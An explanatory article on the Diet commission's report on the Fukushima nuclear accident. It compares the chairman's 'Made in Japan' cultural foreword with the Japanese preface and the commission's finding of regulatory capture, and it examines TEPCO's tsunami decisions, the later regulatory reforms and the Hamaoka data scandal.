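# The Kurokawa report's "Made in Japan" explanation of the Fukushima nuclear accident

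## What the commission said, in English and in Japanese

In July 2012, a commission of Japan's parliament, the Diet, reported that the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima was man-made. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a medical doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan, chaired the commission, whose full name was the National Diet of Japan Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC). The English summary gave two explanations of the accident. In a one-page foreword, Kurokawa called it a disaster "Made in Japan" and attributed it to Japanese culture. A few pages later, the commission as a whole blamed collusion between the government, the nuclear regulators and the company that ran the plant. The foreword for Japanese readers was different and did not include the phrase "Made in Japan".

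### The accident

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned and operated Fukushima Daiichi, a plant of six reactors on Japan's Pacific coast. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. The three reactors then running shut down automatically, but reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, and most ways of cooling it needed electricity. The earthquake also cut the plant off from the grid. Less than an hour later a tsunami came over the seawall and flooded the underground switchboard and the emergency diesel generators, as Suzuki recounts in *Issues for the Second Independent Accident Investigation* (2026). The plant had now lost alternating-current power from both the grid and its own backup generators, a condition called station blackout. Units 1, 2 and 4 lost their direct-current supply too, and operators had to work by flashlight, without working gauges.

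NAIIC's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), the English executive summary, puts the start of core damage in Unit 1 at about 18:50 that evening. Unit 3 followed on the morning of 13 March and Unit 2 on the evening of 14 March. Hydrogen exploded in the reactor buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes, and the commission estimated that as much as 1,800 square kilometres of Fukushima Prefecture now had a radiation dose of at least 5 millisieverts a year.

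The regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. A separate advisory body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, wrote the safety guidelines.

### The commission and its powers

The Diet commission grew out of the opposition's doubt that a government could investigate itself. Prime Minister Naoto Kan's cabinet had set up its own inquiry in May 2011. *Lessons From Fukushima*, a 2013 comparison of the investigations, says the Liberal Democratic Party, which was in power when Japan built its reactors, also feared that Kan's side would use the inquiry to blame earlier governments. The Diet passed a law for a separate commission on 30 September 2011, and the law took effect a month later. The other two main inquiries were TEPCO's own and a private one under the Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation,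 which Kurokawa led until the Diet post came up.

On 8 December the presiding officers of the two houses appointed Kurokawa and nine other members, including a seismologist, a former chief prosecutor, a science journalist and the head of the commerce society in Okuma, one of the evacuated towns. It was the first commission in Japan's constitutional history to be under the Diet and independent of the executive. It could demand documents, and if someone refused to cooperate, it could ask a joint council of both houses to use the Diet's own investigative powers. According to NAIIC's official Japanese report, *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書*, the commission used its power to demand documents for 13 items and never needed to ask the joint council to act.

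The commission had about six months, in which it held more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews with 1,167 people, made nine visits to nuclear plants and sent over 2,000 requests for material to TEPCO, the regulators and others. Its surveys drew replies from 10,633 evacuees and 2,415 people who had been working at the plant. All 19 of its meetings were open to the public, and all but the first were broadcast online with simultaneous English interpretation. Radiation was too high for anyone to inspect the damaged reactors. The commission did not consider the future of nuclear power in Japan.

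### The chairman's message

Kurokawa's foreword to the English summary, headed "Message from the Chairman", begins with a view he shared with the rest of the commission, that the earthquake and tsunami were natural but the accident was man-made, and that people could and should have foreseen and prevented it. He then turns to the mindset behind the negligence, which he says the report "cannot fully convey – especially to a global audience". By his own description, then, the cultural passage was an addition to the findings, written with foreign readers in mind.

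Kurokawa then called the accident "Made in Japan" and gave a cultural explanation: "Its fundamental causes are to be found in the ingrained conventions of Japanese culture". The five conventions he named were reflexive obedience, reluctance to question authority, devotion to "sticking with the program", groupism and insularity. He did not define them or tie any of them to a particular decision at TEPCO or NISA.

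He went on to say that if other Japanese had been in the place of those responsible, the result "may well have been the same". This could mean that anyone in those posts would have faced the same pressures and given way. Kurokawa and Ninomiya (2018) argued something similar in *Examining Regulatory Capture*, saying that unless the structures change, new people can fill the same positions and repeat their predecessors' mistakes. But in 2012 he wrote "other Japanese" directly after a list of national traits, and most readers would take him to mean that nationality made the difference.

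The middle of the message is more about institutions. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, government and business embraced nuclear power for energy security, and the bureaucracy that promoted it also regulated it. A close-knit elite came to have little regard for anything "not invented here". Officials learned that their first duty was to defend their own organisation's interests, and at the extreme they put that duty above public safety. Kurokawa said this was why the industry failed to learn from the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. He added that resisting regulatory pressure had become accepted practice, which is hard to reconcile with reflexive obedience.

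He closed by writing that the report harshly criticised many individuals and organisations, but that its purpose was to learn rather than to lay blame. He wrote that the most important lesson was one every Japanese citizen should reflect on.

### The commission's conclusions

The conclusions that follow in the same English summary come from the whole commission and do not list the five traits as causes. The commission attributed the accident to collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and to a lack of governance by all of them. It located the root causes in "the organizational and regulatory systems that supported faulty rationales for decisions and actions". It also used the term regulatory capture, which means that a regulator serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. It cited specific evidence, such as earthquake reinforcement that NISA had let TEPCO put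 off.

Like Kurokawa, the commission's members refused to blame the accident on particular people, and they warned that replacing staff or renaming agencies would be cosmetic. But Kurokawa, in his chairman's message, attributed the individuals' conduct to national culture, while the commission attributed it to organisations, rules and laws, which a parliament can change.

Some of the members' wording resembles three of the traits Kurokawa named. They wrote of an "organization-driven mindset", a habit of following precedent, and an "insular attitude" among regulators who ignored international standards. But the commission attributed these to the bodies it had investigated and made no claim about Japanese people in general.

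### The Japanese preface

Kurokawa also signed the preface to the Japanese report, which is a different text. In it he asked why an accident that people should have foreseen had happened, and traced the fundamental cause to Japan's years of rapid economic growth, when politicians, officials and business leaders were pursuing nuclear power together as national policy. He wrote that this led to *kisei no toriko*, "captive of regulation", which he glossed in English as "Regulatory Capture", a term that does not appear in the chairman's message. The Japanese preface does not contain "Made in Japan", the five traits, or even *bunka*, the ordinary Japanese word for culture.

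The next sentence, though, goes beyond the nuclear industry. Kurokawa listed nearly fifty years of one-party rule, the hiring of each year's graduates in a batch, promotion by seniority, lifetime employment, and the *omoikomi*, or fixed assumption, of the Japanese people who took all this for granted. He glossed that word too, as "mindset".

How much causal weight the mindset carries depends partly on the translator. *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident "Made in Japan"?* (Ikeda, 2012) says that the fabric of capture gave rise to the employment system, and adds the mindset as a further element. An unsigned translation that Arudou (2016) posted in *Fukushima Official Disaster Report E/J translation differences* lists the mindset and the employment system among the factors that contributed to capture. The Japanese is less explicit about causation than either translation. In a passage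 about fundamental causes, it says roughly that these things were found "there", without stating how they are connected.

The rest of the preface has a similar emphasis. Kurokawa described "single-track elites" who rose by year of entry and put following precedent and protecting the organisation ahead of protecting lives. They closely resemble the bureaucrats in the English message. He recalled Kan'ichi Asakawa, a scholar from Fukushima who had warned a century earlier about Japan's inability to change, and he called for drastic reform of the country's social structure and of the Japanese mindset. NAIIC's *ダイジェスト版*, a short digest, has an abridged preface that omits Asakawa and the call for reform but keeps the passage on lifetime employment and mindset.

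The two forewords do differ, but less than some critics claimed. Katz (2012), in *Telling foreigners Japanese culture caused Fukushima*, contrasted cultural explanations for foreigners with "the lack of them in the Japanese version". The Japanese foreword does omit the five traits and the word "culture", but in it Kurokawa still attributed the accident partly to how Japanese people thought. He tied this mindset to particular institutions and a particular period, whereas in the English foreword he described ingrained conventions without dating them. The Japanese foreword is also plainer about responsibility. Kurokawa wrote there that past and present governments, the regulators and TEPCO had lacked a sense of responsibility for protecting lives and society.

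The two versions also differ in their conclusions, which few commentators examined. The English summary faults TEPCO for "obeying and relying upon" METI's bureaucracy. The Japanese passage describes something closer to the reverse, a company that had strong influence over energy policy and regulation but avoided facing criticism itself and pushed responsibility onto officials. The versions also disagree about who asked the power companies to write the justification for ignoring a long station blackout. The English names NISA, while the Japanese names the Nuclear Safety Commission, which had taken that position in 1993.

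A notice in NAIIC's global edition of the summary states that the Japanese version is official and prevails wherever it differs from the English. It describes the English text as selected elements of the report, provided for the convenience of people who don't read Japanese. The commission released an English translation of the full report in October 2012, when the chairman's message had already been in the news for three months. On its web page, as reproduced by Mediaterre (2012), the commission called this a direct translation and repeated that the Japanese text prevails.

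### How the difference came to light

At a news conference at the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan the day after publication, reporters asked Kurokawa why the Japanese and English differed. *Western media*, Nakai's report for the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, quotes his answer: "If you are Japanese, you would understand by reading the original version." He may have meant that a Japanese reader would infer the cultural point from the mention of lifetime employment and mindset, but he did not say so there. Nakai also reports objections in the British and American press that blaming culture lets individuals escape responsibility. Like much of the foreign coverage, Nakai's article attributes the cultural finding to the commission's report, although the finding came from the chairman's foreword.

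Kurokawa replied to the criticism on his website, writing that the Japanese overview and the English summary were similar in length but differed in content. This meant the discrepancy was not a translation error, but it did not explain why he had told the two audiences different things.

Okumura (2012), replying to Katz on a discussion list at the University of Tokyo, guessed that a professional writer who was a native English speaker had written the English message. It read that way to him, and the English summary had come out at the same time as the Japanese report, which left no time for ordinary translation. He thought the affair was minor and that Kurokawa had been venting.

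Four years later Roger Schreffler, a journalist and former president of the Foreign Correspondents' Club, made a more serious allegation in a letter, which Arudou published with a disclaimer that the views were Schreffler's. Schreffler alleged that Kurokawa had hired a publicity consultant, a former speechwriter for Nissan chief executive Carlos Ghosn, and had worked with the consultant to alter the preface for foreign readers without the commission's approval. He also alleged that the consultant was editing the club's magazine at the time, and he attached documents that he described as records of the hiring. Okumura's guess is consistent with Schreffler's account but cannot confirm it, because the guess was an inference from style.

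Kurokawa spoke at the club again on 10 March 2016, and the moderator asked him about the two versions. According to Schreffler, Kurokawa accepted that the content differed and said this was because time had been short, he had been summarising his own opinion, and Japanese is a less concise language. He also reportedly likened his remarks on culture to the work of well-known foreign writers on Japan, including the anthropologist Ruth Benedict. If that account is right, who drafted the English matters less than Schreffler supposed. A hired writer may have chosen the phrase "Made in Japan", but Kurokawa signed the message and four years later described it as his own view.

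Kurokawa later softened the "Made in Japan" explanation. In their 2018 article, he and Ninomiya made regulatory capture the main finding and treated Japanese social norms as an underlying factor that had made the accident more likely. They wrote that culture need not be static and that groupthink and collusion can take hold in many countries.

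## How the regulator came to serve the industry

The commission's own explanation, regulatory capture, is a concept from economics. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire their regulation and have it run for their benefit. Capture can happen in several ways, and a remedy for one may not work against another.

The simplest explanation is material interest. Officials or their agency gain something by going along with the industry, such as later jobs, political support or an escape from embarrassment. A regulator can also depend on the industry's knowledge. Suzuki, in *Creating the "shape of this country"*, defines capture largely as operators using their greater knowledge of the technology and their own sites to water down the regulator's rules. The chapter concludes a review of the decade after the accident by the 10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear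 Accident (2022). The legal scholar James Kwak added "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share the industry's outlook because they identify with its people, look up to them or move in the same circles. Such regulators may be honest and well informed and still side with the industry. The culture here is that of a profession or social set, so evidence of cultural capture is not in itself evidence for the chairman's claim about Japan.

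NAIIC described all three forms to some degree, though it did not sort its findings under these headings. It was most explicit about knowledge, writing that the regulators' lack of expertise had resulted in capture. The material interests it described belonged more to organisations than to individual officials. Regulators and operators had both told the public that the plants were safe, so both stood to lose if a safety problem closed a reactor or gave its opponents grounds to sue. On shared outlook, the commission described a cosy relationship among regulators, operators and academics, and said regulators were so committed to the idea that plants were safe that they were reluctant to write new rules. It offered less on status, which would require evidence of how officials regarded the people they regulated.

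Kurokawa and Ninomiya point out that neither Japanese nuclear regulator started out independent, although the word "capture" can suggest that an industry took over a regulator that once was. NISA was part of METI from its creation, and the Nuclear Safety Commission began inside the Science and Technology Agency, which dated from the 1950s and helped to promote nuclear power. The regulators served a state policy as well as the companies that carried it out.

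### Blackouts and earthquakes

Station blackout is the clearest case of the regulator's dependence on the industry. When the Nuclear Safety Commission reviewed its design guidelines in 1990, it explicitly ruled out the need to consider a prolonged loss of alternating-current power, according to the private inquiry, the Independent Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident. According to the English account by the Diet commission (NAIIC), NISA told the operators that they need not consider a blackout because the probability was small and other measures were in place. It then asked them to write a report explaining why. Whichever agency made the request, it asked the regulated companies to justify a conclusion it had already reached. NISA failed to answer several requests for the evidence, and NAIIC had to use its legal power to get it.

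Because of the omission, TEPCO wrote its emergency manual assuming that operators would be able to read their instruments, and included no instructions for a long blackout. Planners had also assumed that direct-current power would remain available during a blackout.

The regulators wrote a stricter earthquake standard, but NISA did not make TEPCO meet it. The original design of Unit 1 allowed for a peak ground acceleration of 265 gal, about 27% of the acceleration of gravity, which the commission called remarkably low. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its seismic guideline, and NISA told operators to check their existing plants against it (a "backcheck"). TEPCO's interim report on Unit 5, in March 2008, assumed 600 gal and declared the seismic protection adequate. The report covered only the reactor building and seven of the many other important safety items, and NISA accepted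 it in 2009. TEPCO's reports on the other five units were just as limited.

The full backcheck was due in June 2009, but TEPCO decided internally to move the deadline to January 2016, and NISA tacitly consented. The company had learned from the interim work that the plant needed many reinforcements, but by March 2011 it had made none at Units 1 to 3. If NISA had wanted to insist, it would have had little law to rely on because, as Kurokawa and Ninomiya explain, operators had no legal duty to backfit, or bring old plants up to new standards.

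The postponed deadline is strong evidence of how NISA treated TEPCO, but it is less certain that the missing reinforcements contributed to the meltdowns. The commission suspected that the shaking had caused a small coolant leak in Unit 1, and that one of the unit's emergency power systems might have failed before the water arrived. Part of its argument was that TEPCO's arrival times for the tsunami came from a wave gauge 1.5 kilometres offshore. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which replaced NISA, re-examined the matter in 2014 and concluded that the tsunami had flooded that power system.

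### The tsunami estimate and the missing seawall

NISA took its tsunami standard from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE), which in 2002 published a method for estimating the height of tsunami that a nuclear plant should withstand. The commission found that the JSCE had settled on the method through an unclear process, with improper involvement by the power companies, and that NISA had accepted it without examining its validity.

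According to the JSCE's own account, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission both cited the method. Those citations do not establish whether its assumptions held at Fukushima. When TEPCO used the method, it assumed that no major tsunami earthquake would occur off Fukushima Prefecture. In July 2002 the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded that one of about magnitude 8 could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima.

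From 2006, NISA and TEPCO knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA published nothing about its evaluations and kept no records of them, so outsiders could not find out. The commission accused TEPCO of delaying tactics, such as lobbying and presenting alternative studies. TEPCO used a biased calculation to argue that a large tsunami was improbable, and also objected that probabilistic methods were too uncertain to act on.

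The details of why TEPCO built no seawall became public only between 2017 and 2019, when its engineers testified at the trial of former executives. Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance*, another chapter of the ten-year review, notes that the earlier accident reports lack these details. By the end of 2007 TEPCO's civil engineers had decided to adopt the government's 2002 assessment. In spring 2008 the company's contractor calculated that the assessment implied a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at a site that stood 10 metres above the sea. (In 2011 the water reached about 14 metres.) The engineers began to study a seawall and an offshore breakwater.

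Their superiors resisted. Kazuhiko Yamashita, the second most senior manager in their department, later told prosecutors that measures against a tsunami that high had seemed unrealistic, and admitted he had no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask the JSCE to study the question and to keep the old design height until it answered. Makoto Takao, one of the engineers, testified that he had "lost heart". His manager, Toshiaki Sakai, saw the decision as a way to gain time.

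The study then delayed all the other work. In 2009 the engineers proposed a joint team from several groups to plan countermeasures, but the JSCE had not yet settled the tsunami's height. When Sakai raised the problem with the manager responsible for the seismic design of components, the manager replied that nobody could ask busy manufacturers to work on a tsunami of unknown height.

TEPCO's managers made this decision themselves, so regulatory capture does not explain why they made it. But it helps explain how they could leave the matter unresolved for nearly three years, because NISA knew the company was putting off countermeasures and gave it no specific instructions.

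In early 2011 it looked as if that might change. The earthquake headquarters was revising its assessment to include traces of past tsunamis, and Takao told Muto on 22 February that NISA might issue instructions once the revision came out. On 3 March TEPCO staff met officials from the headquarters' secretariat and asked them to alter a passage that could be read to mean that giant earthquakes had struck the area repeatedly. A draft dated 8 March, three days before the earthquake, had a new sentence saying that the data were insufficient to tell.

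TEPCO said in its 2012 report that its staff could not possibly have imagined such a disaster, and in later lawsuits it called its precautions reasonable. The criminal court acquitted the former executives because it found that a huge tsunami had not been foreseeable. Suzuki takes the ruling to mean that failing to plan for the tsunami was not an offence because the executives had no legal obligation to do so. If that is right, the acquittal resulted partly from the weak rules that the commission criticised.

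### Severe accidents and the American measures

In 1991 a panel of the Nuclear Safety Commission decided that operators should use their own expertise to plan for severe accidents, those that go beyond a plant's design and can damage the core. The authorities would not regulate the details. The companies planned for internal causes such as human error but not for earthquakes or tsunamis. Some of the equipment they installed for severe accidents was weaker than the ordinary safety equipment, which defeated its purpose.

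In 2010 the regulators began to lean towards binding rules, and the companies lobbied through their association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies (FEPC), to slow them down. The commission considered this lobbying important enough to call the regulators "captives" of TEPCO and the FEPC in a section heading of its full report, which Mediaterre reproduced.

Another of the commission's examples fits capture less well. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US regulator ordered American plants to prepare to keep their reactors cool even if an explosion or fire destroyed large parts of the site. The measures were in subsection B.5.b of the order, and NISA did not pass them on to TEPCO. The commission thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed them on and TEPCO had then adopted them. It is doubtful that TEPCO would have adopted them, given what it did with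 its own engineers' tsunami estimate. And an agency that fails to pass useful information to a company is not obviously serving it. The commission blamed the regulators' negative attitude towards knowledge from overseas, which is closer to the insularity in the chairman's message than to capture.

### What TEPCO stood to lose

According to the commission, TEPCO had two main motives for resisting new rules. The first was that they would interfere with running the plants. A requirement that applied to existing reactors could mean a shutdown and an expensive refit, at a time when nuclear power was becoming less profitable and management was cutting costs. The second was that new rules would weaken the company in lawsuits. The industry maintained that its plants were already safe, and opponents in court could treat any new requirement as an admission that they were not.

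The same priorities affected what TEPCO counted as a risk. At its risk-management meetings, TEPCO discussed loss of public trust and lower operating rates for the reactors, but never listed a severe accident as a risk. TEPCO explained that nuclear safety was not recorded at the central meetings because it was the job of the on-site plant department.

Past assurances of safety also constrained the regulators. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission began revising its emergency guidelines to match new international standards. It worried that residents who had often been told nuclear power was safe would ask why they now needed more protection, and that their concern might turn into opposition to a plan to use plutonium fuel. The revision was still under way when the accident happened. Fewer than 15% of the evacuees who answered the Kurokawa commission's survey had ever had evacuation training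 for a nuclear disaster.

### Where obedience comes in

Little of this looks like reflexive obedience. TEPCO put off a regulator's deadline by more than six years, fought new rules and tried to change the wording of a government assessment. The commission also wrote that TEPCO obeyed METI. Both can be true, because METI shared TEPCO's interest in promoting nuclear power, while NISA was supposed to restrain it.

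Examples of obedience are easier to find after 11 March. NAIIC wrote that a management mindset of "obedience to authority" had hindered TEPCO's emergency response, and Okuyama describes two cases. On 12 March a senior TEPCO figure told Masao Yoshida, the plant's head, to stop pumping seawater into Unit 1 because the prime minister had not yet approved it, but Yoshida did not comply. Two days later the engineers on site, backed by specialists at head office, wanted to vent Unit 2's containment vessel before injecting water into the reactor. TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, who had no training in nuclear engineering, told Yoshida to inject the water first, as the chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission had suggested.

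People inside TEPCO also showed deference before the accident. The civil engineers accepted a decision they thought was wrong, although they made a new proposal a year later. Sakai advised a subordinate to win the support of about 80% of the relevant departments before taking a proposal to a meeting. These habits probably made it easier for managers to shelve the tsunami estimate, but they do not explain why the managers, who were the ones dealing with NISA, wanted to shelve it.

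### The recommended reforms and the new regulator

Several of the commission's seven recommendations dealt with regulatory capture. The commission wanted a permanent Diet committee to supervise the regulator and the Diet to make the final choice of the regulator's commissioners. The new agency should be independent of the operators, politics and the government bodies that promoted nuclear power, and should publish minutes of its meetings with all of them. Officials who joined it from a ministry should not be allowed to go back, which the commission called the no-return rule. Operators should stop using the FEPC to negotiate with regulators. The commission also wanted the law to set rules for backfitting old reactors and criteria for closing them. The remaining recommendations covered crisis management, public health and further independent inquiries.

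Independence addresses a regulator's material interests but does not give it expertise. To build expertise, the commission recommended staff who met international standards and exchanges with foreign regulators. These measures might also have made the regulator less likely to share the industry's outlook.

Some of the reforms were already in progress. The Diet had amended the nuclear laws in June 2012, before the commission reported, and the resulting requirements, including backfitting, took effect in July 2013. In September 2012 the NRA, under the Ministry of the Environment instead of METI, replaced both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission.

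Parliamentary supervision came more slowly. Kurokawa and Ninomiya wrote that by 2018 the lower house had called the commission's members to only one hearing and the upper house had taken no substantial action. In 2017, however, Kurokawa became chairman of an advisory board to the lower house's special committee on nuclear power. A 2016 IAEA review found that the law did not give the NRA's inspectors enough freedom to go where they wanted and respond quickly. Kurokawa and Ninomiya called the changes cosmetic and said the structures of capture were still in place, although Kurokawa was not a neutral judge of how the government had treated his recommendations.

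In the ten-year review, Suzuki complained of almost the opposite, that the NRA had become isolated. Tsuyoshi Shiina, who had worked for the Diet commission's secretariat, called the NRA's approach "homework" regulation: the agency sets detailed requirements, the companies meet them, and everyone treats compliance as safety. The NRA insisted on holding its discussions with operators in public because its first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, feared that closed meetings would arouse suspicion. George Apostolakis, a former member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told the reviewers that the rules were so expensive that they were "killing the industry". Suzuki worried more that companies that have met the requirements have no reason to look for dangers the regulator missed, and that the public acquires a new "safety myth" in place of the old one.

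The two criticisms are not quite contradictory, because a regulator could keep its distance from the companies and still not be open enough. Suzuki also cites press reports that NRA members had privately settled a policy on volcanic ash before discussing it in public.

Suzuki's proposed remedy is riskier than it may look. The NRA would set objectives, each company would decide how to meet them, and the agency would check the result. This resembles the 1991 decision to leave severe accidents to the operators, except that the NRA would have to approve what the companies did. That approval protects the public only if the agency can judge the companies' work for itself.

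### Hamaoka

The NRA's review of the Hamaoka plant, southwest of Tokyo, tested that ability. The plant stands in the expected source area of a major Nankai Trough earthquake, and its owner, Chubu Electric Power, shut it down in 2011 at the government's request. The company applied in 2014 and 2015 for the reviews it needed to restart two reactors. In January 2026 it admitted that it might have chosen earthquake data selectively.

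Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) describes the method. Chubu had told the NRA that it generated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and used the one closest to the average as representative. In fact, its employees picked the wave they wanted and then chose the other 19 to make it look average. A committee of outside lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments and found false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208. It lacked the material to reach a conclusion on the other 17.

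World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that the committee found the falsification had begun by about 2012 and that staff had felt pressure from senior management over delays to the restart. Senior management dismissed concerns that whistleblowers raised in 2019 and 2021. In September 2026 Chubu announced that it would withdraw its applications and that its president and chairman would resign. It submitted an improvement plan in late November, according to Nippon.com's *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). On 1 December Xinhua, citing Japanese media, reported that the NRA's secretariat had put the case in the most serious of four categories and that a penalty was likely before the end of the year.

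By September 2026, 15 reactors had restarted and 17 more, including Hamaoka's two, were at some stage of review. The government's February 2025 energy plan calls for "maximum use" of nuclear power, so the NRA is reviewing reactors at a time when the government again wants the plants running.

Hamaoka differs from the capture the commission described. TEPCO could postpone its seismic review with NISA's consent, whereas Chubu's staff evidently thought they had to deceive the NRA to pass its review. That suggests the new rules had some force. But the NRA still relied on Chubu for the calculations, and the falsified data stayed in a review that had been running for more than a decade.

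## Does Japanese culture explain the accident?

Kurokawa stated the cultural explanation without arguing for it. Written out as an argument, it would go roughly like this:

1. Japanese people are more obedient, group-minded and insular than other people.
2. These traits led people at TEPCO and the regulators to make the decisions that caused the accident.
3. People without the traits would have decided differently.

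Kurokawa remarked that other Japanese people in the same posts might have acted the same way. To show that foreigners would have done better, he would have needed evidence about how French or American managers behave in such posts, and he offered none.

### Are the traits Japanese?

The historian Naoko Shimazu wrote in a Guardian article, reprinted by The Hindu, that obedience, insularity and the other traits the chairman blamed exist in every society. She also placed his message in a long tradition. More than a century ago, Inazo Nitobe wrote *Bushido*, in English, to explain Japan's rapid modernisation by the values of the samurai. During the post-war boom, many popular books explained why the Japanese were unique, mostly to account for their economic success. The Japanese name for this literature is Nihonjinron, "discourse on Japaneseness". Shimazu thought such explanations appealed to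 foreigners as much as to the Japanese, because both could hide behind a "cultural curtain" and look no further.

The historian Toshihiro Higuchi, in *Japan's culture*, raised the related problem that commentators had once used the same traits to explain Japan's successes. This does not refute Kurokawa, because loyalty to the group might help a factory keep up its quality and also stop an engineer from passing on bad news. But if so, the trait alone does not predict whether an organisation will do well or badly, and most of the explanation has to come from the circumstances.

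Other scholars thought the critics had gone too far. On the discussion list where Okumura had answered Katz, Gregory Kasza, a political scientist at Indiana University, agreed that it was absurd to impose a stereotype on 130 million people, but thought it equally absurd to assume that every society holds the same values to the same degree. He gave as examples of stronger group solidarity in Japan the importance of social networks in voting and the tendency of protest movements to organise around local communities instead of national interest groups.

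Kasza is right that a trait can exist everywhere and still be stronger in one place. But showing that it is stronger requires measurement, and Kurokawa gave none. Michael Witt, another contributor to the list, pointed out that there is a huge scientific literature on culture, though he said he didn't know enough about the accident to judge what culture had to do with it.

Even people who accept the cultural explanation disagree about the traits. In *What is the Background of Fukushima Daiichi Accident?* (2013), Toshiro Kitamura, writing from inside the industry at the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute, thought "Made in Japan" was apt. But Kitamura's list of traits includes a preference for peace of mind over actual safety, a fastidious refusal to admit that some risk always remains, and a feeling that everyone should share an inconvenience equally. Kitamura gives the example of Japanese plants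 that required helmets even in office buildings, while a French plant at Chalon did not require visitors to wear them, and calls this way of thinking typical of agricultural people. If supporters can choose different traits after the event, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the explanation.

### Did the traits cause the decisions?

In *Stop blaming Fukushima on Japan's culture*, the political scientist Gerald Curtis (2012) gave two counterexamples to the idea that Japanese people obey reflexively. Masao Yoshida, the plant's head, had kept pumping seawater against instructions, and the Kurokawa report was itself an attack on authority written by a group of Japanese people.

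Kasza replied that nobody who studies culture claims that all members of a large group share the same values, so one disobedient manager doesn't refute a cultural explanation. That seems right about Yoshida, but the commission is a better counterexample. Its members criticised the government, the regulators and TEPCO after the Diet had given them the job and the legal powers to do it. Their position probably had a lot to do with their willingness to criticise, although the Diet may also have picked unusually outspoken people.

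Kitamura's own history of the industry also weakens the cultural explanation. In the early years, members of the power companies' nuclear departments could discuss anything freely. The physicist Hideki Yukawa also dissented openly, resigning from the Atomic Energy Commission in disgust at the rush to import American reactors. Later, as people from the nuclear departments became company presidents and vice-presidents, the departments got special treatment, stopped exchanging staff with the rest of the company and developed their own culture. By the 1980s and 1990s, views from below no longer reached the top freely. The departments changed a great deal in two or three decades, and the national character is unlikely to have changed as much.

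Going along with the group could also favour safety. The government's 2002 assessment of the Japan Trench counted a tsunami earthquake in 1611 among three past examples. According to the Tokyo High Court's judgment in a suit against TEPCO's former executives, published by the Courts of Japan, one of the experts involved had argued in print that an undersea landslide caused the 1611 tsunami, but he never pressed the point in the meetings and followed the general mood. If he had objected, the assessment's warning might have been weaker.

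Kasza doubted that culture could do much to explain a single event like this accident, because the study of culture is meant to explain patterns of behaviour. He suggested asking the decision-makers, and thought a cultural reading might be justified if they said they had acted on cultural expectations. TEPCO's managers have since said, to prosecutors and in court, that they shelved the tsunami estimate for practical reasons. This is some evidence against Kurokawa's explanation, but it isn't decisive, because people do not always notice their own culture's influence, and people under investigation choose their words carefully.

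David Slater of Sophia University in Tokyo objected to a different part of Curtis's argument, the claim that people's choices matter and the cultural context does not. Slater answered that nobody has ever made a choice outside a cultural context, and that cultures develop through individual choices. But this is as true of the engineers who proposed a seawall as of the managers who shelved it, so it doesn't show how much culture contributed to the shelving.

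Yoichi Funabashi, the former journalist who started the private inquiry into the accident, gives a more specific account in The World's *One lesson of the Fukushima nuclear meltdown*. He describes a "nuclear village", a closed world of operators and regulators in which "regulators pretended to regulate". Its members resisted public scrutiny and foreign safety technology, and came to believe that their reactors were the safest in the world. Funabashi attributes this to a society too homogeneous and conformist to tolerate dissent.

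Kurokawa had much better evidence about the "nuclear village" than about Japanese society. The way NISA dealt with TEPCO, for example, is evidence about that small group of engineers and officials. Curtis also thought that the village had a shared culture, but called it "hardly uniquely Japanese". Engineers and officials who spend their careers together could protect one another in any country.

### Comparing nuclear plants

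Comparing plants avoids some of these arguments about what people were thinking. Lipscy, Kushida and Incerti (2013), in *The Fukushima disaster and Japan's nuclear plant vulnerability in comparative perspective*, began with the Japanese plants that the earthquake and tsunami had affected. They found that plant elevation, seawall height, and the location and condition of backup generators were crucial early in the crisis. More height, or waterproofed generators, could have mitigated or prevented the disaster. They then collected the same information for 89 coastal plants worldwide, along with historical records of how high tsunamis and other floods had reached.

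Japanese plants were relatively unprotected by international standards, as the cultural explanation would predict. But protection varied considerably within Japan and abroad, and older plants and those of the largest utilities appeared especially exposed.

The poor Japanese average is compatible with a cultural cause, but also with a weak regulator or with geography, since a seawall of a given height protects less where past tsunamis have been very high. The variation by plant age fits the lack of any legal duty to bring old plants up to new standards. The variation by company size fits regulatory capture, since a large company can more easily resist a regulator. But TEPCO was both the largest utility and an early builder of reactors, so it is difficult to separate the effects of age and size.

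Tohoku Electric Power's Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi, and the tsunami there was about 13 metres high. The site stood 14.8 metres above the sea and sank by about a metre in the earthquake, so the main site stayed dry, but was less than a metre above the water. One of the plant's five external power lines also kept working. Fukushima Daiichi's site was almost five metres lower. According to Kitamura, TEPCO had chosen a low site to save on the electricity needed to pump in seawater.

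Tokai Daini, south of Fukushima, faced a much smaller wave of about 5.4 metres. Its owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, had raised the wall around the seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. Workers had not finished sealing one section, and flooding there disabled one of the three emergency diesel generators, but the other two kept running. A wall of that height would not have saved Fukushima Daiichi. Still, Kitamura credits Japan Atomic Power with acting on outside warnings that TEPCO put off.

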